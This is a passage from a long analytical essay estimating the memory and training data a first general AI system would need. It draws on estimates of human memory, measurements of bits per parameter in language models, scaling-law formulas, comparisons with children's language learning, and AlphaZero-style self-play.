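Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate one part of memory in more detail. They assume that an English speaker knows 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of those words take about 400,000 bits and their rough frequencies another 80,000, while grammar takes only about 700. Nearly all the rest is meaning. They treat each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions and allow one bit per dimension, so each word takes 300 bits and all of them together take 12 million. The total could be as low as 0.1 megabytes or as high as 5. Three hundred bits may be enough to tell an accordion from other objects, but a musician knows far more than that about accordions, and the estimate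 leaves out this further knowledge.

Zheng and Meister instead estimate how fast a person can take in information. A fast typist produces ten characters a second, and English text carries only about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable, so typing runs at 10 bits a second. A champion who memorises a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds takes in about 18 bits a second. Most of their other examples, from computer games to blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. A person who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would take in just under 4 gigabytes in total, or about 7 gigabytes at the card champion's rate.

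*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that these rates measure how much uncertainty a person can remove each second about the outcome of a task. How hard a typist presses a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The manuscript's handwriting doesn't count either, though the typist may notice and remember it. The rate of 10 bits a second is therefore a weaker limit on memory than it appears.

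Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning adds very little. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Learning that lines run within 20 degrees of vertical, when they could have run in any direction, takes only about two bits. That is fair for one simple statistic, but seeing involves much more than the angles of lines. Programs that recognise objects in photographs have millions of learned parameters, and nobody has compressed those into a few bits.

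### Byrnes's ten gigabytes and Cannell's objection

In 2023, Byrnes used language models to estimate that an adult brain holds 10 gigabytes of information or less. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, which he guessed would compress to about 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guessed that it contained 100 times as much knowledge as any one person has about grammar, celebrity gossip, insects and so on, so one person's share would take about one gigabyte. At least a tenth of the cortex seems to hold knowledge of this kind, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes or less. This chain of guesses could easily be off by a factor of ten.

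As a check, he worked out what rate of learning would fill 10 gigabytes in 25 years. That is about 790 million seconds, so 100 bits a second would come to 79 billion bits, or 9.9 gigabytes. He thought 100 bits a second, which is 50 times Landauer's rate, was if anything too fast. Ten gigabytes spread over 10¹⁴ synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

In June 2024 Byrnes loosened the limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes estimated that text at about 3 gigabytes, possibly a lot more, because Peek also memorised phone books, which are hard to compress. But at 600,000 characters per book and one bit per character, 9,000 books of ordinary prose come to less than 0.7 gigabytes, or between three and four bits a second over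 50 years. If the reports are accurate, what Peek memorised would still have fit within the original limit, unless he also stored a great deal about how the pages looked.

In the 2024 addition's other correction, which matters more for a first system, Byrnes came to think that a learner needs far more capacity than the information it ends up with. It may have to keep track of a huge number of hypotheses, almost all false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. Once learning is done, it no longer needs most of that capacity. This would explain why engineers often get a better small model by training a large one and compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If so, $S^*$, the least storage the algorithm needs, is larger for training a system than for running it, and the first designers need enough for training.

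Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, objected that compact storage requires extra compute. A neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its parameters to compute the colour of a single point. A large table of precomputed points takes far more space, but looking one up takes almost no work. Cannell thinks the brain is closer to the table. If so, its 10¹⁴ synapses may hold little information and still all be necessary for thinking quickly. Running a model of that size would take about 10¹⁴ bytes of memory traffic a second, which would require 100 gaming cards, and he has estimated that training one would take around 1,000.

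Byrnes answered that if the brain used extra space to save compute, it should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. On his numbers, GPT-3 needs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations to process a token forwards and backwards, while a tenth of the cortex performs 3 × 10¹² in the third of a second that a thought might take. That would make GPT-3 ten times as efficient as the brain. However, his figure for GPT-3 should be about 10¹², at six operations per parameter. This reduces the gap to a factor of three, which is within the uncertainty about the brain.

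So Cannell's objection still holds, and his general point is standard computer science. It raises the number of gaming cards needed from one to perhaps 1,000. At the card's launch price of about $1,600, these would cost $1.6 million, too much for a hobbyist but not for a start-up with investors.

### What language models store per parameter

Researchers can measure storage much more precisely in language models than in brains, because they control all the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, plus a work city determined by the employer. They then turned these details into short biographies and trained models of many sizes on them. Because the details were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies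 contained. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography comes to about 48 bits plus a few for the name.

The models stored about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the facts about nearly four million of these people. Reaching two bits per parameter required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in various wordings. With 100 exposures, the models stored only one bit per parameter. Cutting the precision of each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce storage, but cutting it to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

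Junk data was much more damaging. When it made up seven-eighths of the training text, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without it. When the useful text was marked, as a web address marks a Wikipedia article, they stored half as much. A team with plenty of storage can therefore waste most of it if its training data is badly organised.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, which makes 704 bits with no pattern to exploit. The higher the probability a trained model gives a string, the fewer bits someone with access to the model needs to write it down. If a string takes only 200 bits, the model must be storing the other 504. As the number of strings grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off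 at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

They then repeated the experiment with ordinary web text. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and only then began to improve on text they had never seen. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to learn what the passages have in common. If so, more storage isn't always better for a learner with little data, because the learner can fill the extra space with details.

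Two papers from 2026 report lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* finds about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* studies small sets of extra parameters that engineers add to a finished model, and finds up to 2.0 bits per parameter. This second figure is a lower limit, because training was short and the measure ignores strings that the model has only partly learned. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on what a model has to store and how long it trains, so 0.8 to 3.6 is a reasonable range.

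To convert this to gigabytes for a current model, we need its number of parameters, which most leading companies keep secret. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates this number from how many obscure facts a model knows. Li asked 201 models 1,400 questions, such as what year a museum opened or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. Among the 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is equivalent to an open model with 3.5 trillion parameters, though its score is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer.

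| Model | Parameters | Storage at 0.8 bits each | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model for a laptop | 7 billion | 0.7 GB | 1.75 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 1 trillion | 100 GB | 250 GB | 450 GB |
| Claude Fable 5 (Li's estimate) | 3.5 trillion | 350 GB | 875 GB | 1,575 GB |

These figures are capacities, and a real model uses part of its capacity on facts that appeared too rarely in its training data to be stored efficiently. Even so, a leading model probably stores tens or hundreds of times as much as a person does. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that a 7-billion-parameter model could already hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They mean the facts and not the wording, since 20 billion words would take about 13 gigabytes even with excellent compression.

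A highly capable system has to beat the best experts in most fields, so it needs to store more than one person remembers. Suppose an expert spends 20,000 hours learning a speciality. That comes to 18 megabytes at Landauer's two bits a second, or 90 megabytes at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second. If there are 10,000 specialities, storing them all would take between 180 and 900 gigabytes, and less once their overlap is counted. This crude estimate misses anything that experts learn but can't show on a test. Still, it suggests that about a terabyte would be enough, and the largest models already have that much. Premise 2 is therefore true if "much" means more than one person remembers, but the evidence is against it if "much" means more than an organisation can buy.

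### The smallest machine that might do

*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* looks for a lower limit on storage by asking which computers are clearly too small, starting with the Commodore 64, a 1982 home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. The parameters of microgpt would fit in it easily, but a typical adult vocabulary wouldn't, at least without compression, because a plain list of 10,000 English words takes 76 kilobytes and people know about twice as many. Even Mollica and Piantadosi's lowest estimate for a language, about 99 kilobytes, is too large for the machine. It also couldn't simulate much of the physical world, since storing nine numbers for each point in a 10 × 10 × 10 cube, before and after one step, would take 72 kilobytes.

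In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level AI that runs at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could do it on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes objects that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold what a person knows about a complicated world. He also argues that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge whenever it is needed.

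The table shows how quickly a learner would fill such machines if it learned without a break and kept everything.

| Machine | Memory | Full at 100 bits a second | Full at 2 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 64 kilobytes | 1.5 hours | 3 days |
| 286 with the most memory it can address | 16 megabytes | about 16 days | about 2 years |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a pocket-sized computer | 4 gigabytes | 11 years | over 500 years |
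| Gaming PC with an RTX 4090 card | 24 gigabytes | 65 years | over 3,000 years |

Whether the 286 has enough memory depends on the rate. Its sixteen megabytes are ten times Mollica and Piantadosi's best estimate for a language, but only about an eighth of Landauer's 10⁹ bits. A program on it might therefore talk fluently while knowing far less than an adult. A 1995 home computer also had a hard disk of several hundred megabytes, enough for everything Landauer thought a person remembers. But the disk read perhaps five megabytes a second, so going through 370 megabytes would take over a minute. Software could get around this only by reading a small part of what is stored for each thought.

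People probably check only some of their memories for each thought. Byrnes imagines someone who looks at a painting and isn't reminded of anything until a friend mentions a silly drawing from school, and then sees the resemblance immediately. If the brain checked every memory for every thought, nobody would need such reminders.

Byrnes gave a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. Ten gigabytes fit comfortably in that card's memory. His looser limit of 100 gigabytes would need five such cards or some slower memory, though he says the higher limit made little difference to his overall view.

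Yudkowsky's and Byrnes's estimates are about mature programs. Byrnes assumes about three years of improvement after the method becomes widely known, and Yudkowsky allows centuries. A first version would almost certainly need more storage, so their estimates show how far the requirement might eventually fall, not what the first designers would need. The fact that nobody has built a general AI on an old computer also proves very little, because nobody had the algorithm. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* nonetheless considers the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer with 8 megabytes of memory, reasonably safe partly because people have had that much computing power for decades without creating a general AI.

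### Looking facts up instead of storing them

A system could save space by keeping its facts outside the model. A small model that reasons well but contains few facts, which some researchers call a cognitive core, could look up the rest with a search engine or on a disk full of books.

Li's results suggest that reasoning and facts take up space differently. On reasoning tests, newer models need far fewer parameters than older ones to get the same score. Li cites a trend of capability per parameter doubling every three and a half months, and gives the example of a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters matching a 2023 model with 70 billion. That example alone would imply a doubling time closer to eleven months. Li found no such trend for facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 percentage points per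 month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If facts had become as compressible as reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.3 points per month.

A system with a good method for arithmetic doesn't need to memorise a thousand sums, but no method can work out the year a particular student contest began. Letting models think for longer before answering raised their scores by 2.3 points on average. The extra thinking helped mostly with moderately obscure facts and not at all with the most obscure ones, presumably because it can help a model recall a fact it has stored but can't supply one it never learned.

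Small reasoning models show the same split. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. In OpenAI's own tests, it solved over 90 per cent of the problems in that year's AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, but answered only about 7 per cent of short factual questions correctly. A larger version with about six times as many parameters scored barely higher on the mathematics but answered more than twice as many of the factual questions correctly.

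This is good evidence that strong mathematical reasoning needs little storage, but weaker evidence that a highly capable system could look up everything else. School mathematics depends on a few facts that come up constantly, whereas a doctor has to recognise that a rash and a recent holiday might be connected before thinking to look up the disease. A system that stores this connection can notice it unprompted, while one that relies on search has to search for the right thing and understand what it finds.

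A system that looks things up also still has to store them somewhere. Disk space is hardly a problem, since 100,000 books at 600 kilobytes each fill only 60 gigabytes. Working memory is a bigger problem, because in the typical design described above a single book takes up 49 gigabytes once the model has processed it. Searching for a few relevant pages uses much less memory, but then the system can use only those pages. A first system could probably move rare facts such as dates and addresses to a disk easily, but the knowledge that experts use to decide what is relevant would have to stay in the model.

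A small core may have to be made from a larger model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, which it made by training existing small models on answers from its own 671-billion-parameter model. That fits Byrnes's point that learning takes more room than using what one has learned. Unless the new algorithm works very differently, its designers would need storage for the large model before they could have the small one.

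## How much data a general learner needs

Premise 3 is that high capability needs a lot of information. Whether it holds depends partly on how many observations a learner needs before it has learned what it can from them. Nobody knows this number for an undiscovered algorithm, but researchers have measured how quickly language models improve when trained on more text, and people learn a great deal from far less.

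### The 2022 scaling formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They summarised the results in one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and $L$ is the error, measured the same way as for microgpt. $E$ is a fixed floor on the error, because even a perfect reader can't fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from training on too few tokens. The researchers chose the remaining constants to fit their results.

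At the time, developers were putting most of their extra compute into larger models and training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. The formula implied that developers should increase parameters and text in roughly equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on a wide range of tests. The leading models of 2022 had been trained on too little text for their size, and adding storage in the form of more parameters was a poor way to improve them.

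The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots on a chart, and found that the constants didn't fit them. The DeepMind team had rounded one exponent too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are $E = 1.8172$ for the floor, $A = 482.01$ and $B = 2085.43$ for the two numerators, and $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the exponents.

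*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to a different collection of web text, requires the two exponents to be equal, and gets 0.353 for both.

### Plenty of one resource, little of the other

The table applies the corrected formula to a system with too little storage, a system with too little text, and a system with enough of both.

| Parameters | Tokens read | Floor | Error from too few parameters | Error from too little text | Total error |
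|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 trillion | 1.82 | 1.77 | 0.04 | 3.63 |
| 1 trillion | 100 million | 1.82 | 0.03 | 2.47 | 4.32 |
| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.82 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.89 |

The 10-million-parameter system fits in 20 megabytes. It has read about as much as a leading model, and unlimited text would only lower its error from 3.63 to 3.59. The system that has read 100 million tokens, or about 670 books, has two terabytes of parameters, and unlimited storage would only lower its error from 4.32 to 4.29. The formula adds the error from limited storage to the error from limited text, so removing one does not reduce the other. The well-supplied system typically gives the right next token a probability of 15 per cent, while the other two give it less than 3 per cent.

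These cases lie far outside the range of the original experiments, and the formula is least accurate when a system has much more of one resource than the other. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very little text per parameter because those runs had much higher errors than the formula predicted. The formula also fails for tiny systems. It gives the bookshelf system described earlier an error of 14.5, which is worse than the 10.4 from guessing at random among 32,000 tokens.

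Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace the problem to the assumption that parameters and text act independently. In their experiments, extra text helped more when the model was larger. They therefore raise the sum of the two shrinking terms to a power $k$:

$$L = E + \left(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the 2022 formula. The best value of $k$ was between 0.31 and 0.45 on two large sets of training runs, but much closer to 1 on the original Chinchilla data. For the largest runs in one set, the average prediction error fell from about 5 per cent to 0.7 per cent. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also finds that the 2022 formula fits poorly at extreme sizes and that this one fits better.

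With the constants from that set, the three systems in the table would have errors of about 4.3, 4.8 and 1.5. The numbers aren't comparable because the training text was different, but the pattern is the same, and the advantage of having both resources is larger. This supports the claim, in the argument for a limited first system, that a shortage of either resource is enough to limit a system, at least if it learns the way current models do.

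### What a different algorithm would change

The constants describe one kind of network, trained in one way on one kind of text. Most language models predict the next word from left to right, but diffusion language models learn to restore missing words in any order. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the formula fits diffusion models with similar exponents. But to make the best use of a given amount of compute, they need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

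Small changes in the constants can greatly change how much text is needed. Under the corrected formula, halving the error from too little text takes $2^{1/0.3658}$, or about 6.7, times as much text. An algorithm that halved $B$ would get the same benefit without any more text, and one that reduced $B$ by a factor of about 12.5 would need only a thousandth as much text to reach the same error. A change in the exponent could matter even more. If $\beta$ were twice as large, each halving would take only 2.6 times as much text.

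A new algorithm might not follow this formula. In theory, the most efficient learner is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. A commenter on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, pointed out that this method needs enormous amounts of data only if the thing it is learning is enormously complex. Nobody can run it, because it needs infinite compute, but it shows that learning in general doesn't require as much text as today's models need.

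### A child's words and a model's tokens

People are the best evidence that a much more efficient learner can exist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A 12-year-old has encountered perhaps 100 million words, about as much text as the trillion-parameter system with an error of 4.32. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, about 75,000 times an adult's total, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, about 200,000 times that total.

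Part of this gap comes from breadth. A leading model knows something about nearly every speciality, while each person knows one or two. The earlier estimate for 10,000 specialities was 180 to 900 gigabytes. At about half a byte of information per token of English, even a perfect reader would have to read 360 billion to 1.8 trillion tokens to absorb that much, unless the specialities overlap a lot or much of their content follows from general principles. So a system that beats experts in most fields probably needs far more text than one person reads. But breadth can't explain why a model trained on only 200 million tokens doesn't become a competent adult in even one field.

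Models also need a lot of data when they learn a new skill after their main training. Patel writes that AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and scoring guides, even for a task such as polishing a Word document. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, which models learned about from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and could not have mastered from the original paper alone. Yet the same models can learn many new tasks from a few examples in their instructions, so how efficient a learner looks depends heavily on what it already knows.

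Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, the first two rounds suggested that borrowing some ideas from how children learn language helps, as does recombining the data in new ways. Entrants struggled to combine pictures and text efficiently. Ordering the text from easy to hard brought little improvement.

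A child also learns from seeing, and the LessWrong essay tries to count this too. Each eye sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 300 terabytes by the age of 12, or 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. If this is the right comparison, the child has had more data than the model. But Patel and Byrnes both object that people who are born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, and Byrnes adds that the same is true of deafblind people. So most of those 300 terabytes can't be necessary for general intelligence, though sight may well make learning easier.

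### Why people need so much less

One explanation is that evolution has already done most of the learning. In a 2018 experiment described in the LessWrong essay, Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple platform game, then disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects. Players who had finished the original in under two minutes needed more than 20 when the main visual clues were gone. Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned from scratch, because it had never relied on such clues. The experiment shows how much prior knowledge helps, but the players had already spent years learning about ladders, so we can't tell from it how much of that knowledge was inherited.

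The genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. Patel thinks that evolution instead found good settings for learning, and the LessWrong essay adds that children also have built-in rewards, such as curiosity, that direct them towards useful experience. Such settings and rewards would be part of a first AI's algorithm. Its designers would have to discover them, but wouldn't need a billion years of recorded experience to build them in.

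Another explanation is that brains are simply bigger. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, and larger models learn more from each token. The scaling formula lets us estimate how far this could go. When a developer divides a fixed amount of compute in the best way between parameters and text, the two shrinking terms satisfy

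$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the corrected constants, this makes the error from too few parameters almost equal to the error from too little text. An infinitely large model would have none of the first error, so the second could grow to about 2.05 times its previous size without raising the total. That would let the developer cut the text by a factor of $2.05^{1/0.3658}$, or about 7. Patel gets about 10 from the original constants, and the formula of Videau and colleagues gives 3 or 8, depending on the data. Even infinite size would therefore close only a tiny part of the 100,000-fold gap. This doesn't rule out an algorithm that makes much better use of size, but then most of the gain would come from the algorithm.

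That leaves the possibility that brains have a better way of learning. Byrnes suspects it is a kind of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings behave and uses that knowledge to plan and to practise in simulation. EfficientZero V2, a program of this type, learned 26 Atari games from about two hours of play each. It beat the human reference score on 15 of them, but on *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points against the human reference of about 70,000. Byrnes thinks simulated practice should count when we compare machines with people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played 40 million games against itself. Even if it could have learned the rules from 100 of them, he would still want to count the rest. That seems fair for a comparison with brains, but simulated games need compute but no new data, so a team that is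 short of data has good reason to leave them out of its count.

According to the LessWrong essay, prior knowledge, size and known methods together explain most of the gap, so no major discovery is needed. Byrnes disagrees, and his best example is driving, which a teenager learns in a few dozen hours after years of general experience. He says no existing algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. The author replied with a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of a current Tesla's computer. Two years is still far more than 30 hours, so I find Byrnes more convincing on this point, though a missing algorithm could be a modest extension of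 existing ones.

### Training with limited data and ample compute

For years, AI companies had little reason to economise on text because they could easily collect more, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold a year.

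The simplest response is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but the benefit falls quickly after that. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that diffusion models resist this much better, plausibly because each pass hides different words for them to predict.

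Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens, about one adult's lifetime supply, if compute were unlimited. Their ordinary training method reached an error of 3.75 at best, and making the model ten times larger improved this by less than 0.1. They then increased weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero to discourage memorising, to up to 30 times its usual strength, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. By extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated a best possible error of 3.17. The ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The best combination they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the ordinary method would with 3.75 times as much text.

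The gain was larger when Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored slightly higher than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. The improved system doesn't have to stay large, because in another experiment they trained one small model to imitate a group of eight and it kept 83 per cent of the group's advantage.

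Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens, roughly as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered. They saved many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model during training, had each version learn partly from the predictions of the one before, and combined them all at the end. After 960 total passes through the text, the result matched ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text, or 16 times as much when measured on test questions.

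This took about 10²¹ operations, assuming six per parameter per token over 960 passes. That is twice as many as the library-sized model in the earlier table used, though that model read 150 times as much text. The combined system still answered only 49 per cent of an easy set of school science questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. Most 12-year-olds, who have encountered about as many words as the system was trained on, would probably do better.

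A gain of 13 or 16 times is large for a few years' work, but small next to a gap of around 100,000 times. Kim and colleagues found that all their methods had nearly the same data exponent, between 0.23 and 0.24, so their improvements mostly changed the constant in front. Nobody has tested this at trillions of tokens, but if the pattern holds for larger datasets, the saving would be the same multiple however much text a developer has.

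Models may be able to learn some of what they learn from text from other data. In a 2026 experiment described in the LessWrong essay, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on grid patterns generated by simple rules. The patterns contained no facts about the world, but the model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Presumably it had practised finding hidden rules, which also helps with reading.

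If someone finds a much more efficient algorithm, Forethought expects it to work in many fields. The learning algorithm that mastered chess can also master Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Kim and colleagues' large saving in mathematics modestly supports this view. A first system built on such an algorithm could have a small $I^*$ (the least information it needs), but it would still have to learn the facts of each field from somewhere.

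### Guessing relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky once suggested that $I^*$ could be extremely small. He wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, and might do so from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

Three frames give three heights. In Newton's theory, these are just enough to work out the apple's starting height, its starting speed and the strength of gravity, leaving no data to test the theory. Any other theory with three adjustable numbers could fit equally well. Gravity might be constant, or weaken with distance from the Earth's centre, or depend on the time of day. Over a fall of one metre, Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by less than a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam image might cover a millimetre, so no learner, however intelligent, could detect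 the difference from the frames.

Counting bits gives a sense of how many theories would remain. If the image is 1,000 pixels high, each of the three heights carries about 10 bits, for a total of about 30. Thirty bits can cut a list of theories to about a billionth of its length. But there are $2^{1000}$ possible theories that take 1,000 bits to write down, so about $2^{970}$ of them would remain. The frames contain millions of other bits, and Yudkowsky could say that shadows, reflections and bent grass are evidence too. But most of those bits describe colours and lighting, and a learner would first have to work out that it was looking at a three-dimensional world.

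Yudkowsky did say "as a hypothesis", which is weaker than saying the system would know relativity to be true. A system that listed every possible theory in order of length would eventually reach general relativity without seeing a single frame of the apple. But if the theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, the system would have to list about 10³⁰⁰ shorter ones first.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, makes a related objection. Its author accepts that the three images might contain enough information but doesn't think a superintelligence could extract it. Every inference has to build on earlier ones, and each step takes time. A system can skip a step only if it has already learned the result or somebody built it in. On this view, training mostly consists of storing useful concepts so that later problems need fewer steps, and a superintelligence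 that knows nothing is impossible.

The author compares this to finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains the answer, but checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the age of the universe. The comparison is weakened by the fact that nobody has to check every route. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1.9 million that is within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. Clever methods can avoid much of the work, so we can't infer how many steps a problem requires from the fact that it requires some. The essay's author admits that the number for discovering gravity is unknown and might be small.

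The point about prior knowledge still holds despite this criticism. Einstein started with Newton's theory, the physics of light and a geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier. A system that already had all of these might well think of general relativity while watching an apple fall, but it would have learned very little from the apple.

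## Whether a system can go beyond what people already know

Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 without running an experiment of his own. Some of the best evidence for it was already published. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, a discrepancy that had puzzled astronomers since 1859. But general relativity also predicts how far the Sun bends passing starlight, and thought alone could not confirm that. Astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to photograph the stars around the Sun.

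The second half of premise 3 is that the designers' information caps what their system can do. Whether it does depends on what information they lack.

- Some unknown things already follow from what people have written down, and enough thought will bring them out. A proof of an unsolved problem in mathematics is the clearest case.
- Some are facts about the world that nobody has measured, such as whether a new drug is safe. Finding them takes an experiment.
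- Some don't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a product that no one has sold yet.
- Some are beyond prediction, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they swamp the forecast.

### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

A language model learns by imitating what people wrote, so it might seem that it could never be better than the best of them. For a perfect imitator, this is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who answer the same questions, where $f_i$ gives the probability of each answer from expert $i$. A perfect imitator learns the average of the experts, so its score $R$ is the average of their scores:

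$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model trained to imitate people can avoid many of their mistakes if it imitates them less faithfully. Developers can run it at low temperature, a setting that makes it give its most probable answer nearly every time. Suppose 100 chess players face the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 make 20 different mistakes, three players to each. A perfect imitator would play the best move 40 per cent of the time. At low temperature it would play that move nearly every time, as if the players had voted.

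Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models of 50 million parameters, trained on games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the moves and results as text, not the rules. One model learned from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300. Both played at a rating of about 1500 at the lowest temperature, where a model almost always picks the move it has given the highest probability. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than the players it learned from. The likely reason is that stronger players' choices vary less, and the move statistics support this. A model that picks the most common move will also repeat any mistake that most of the players make.

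The theory also covers experts who each know one subject and guess at random in the others. A vote can beat all of them, because the random guesses are spread across the options while the informed votes go to the right answer. This case is closer to a general system that learns from specialists in every field. But averaging can't find a move that none of the players considered. Zhang and colleagues describe their effect as just "denoising of errors" and don't present it as evidence that a model could devise something an expert couldn't.

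### Learning without a teacher

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human examples. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of which side will win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search through 1,600 continuations. The search usually found a better move than the one the network rated highest. The program then trained the network to predict the search's choice and the game's winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better moves for further training.

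After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a similar network on games by strong human players. That network predicted human moves better, but it lost to the self-taught one.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. After nine hours of training in chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

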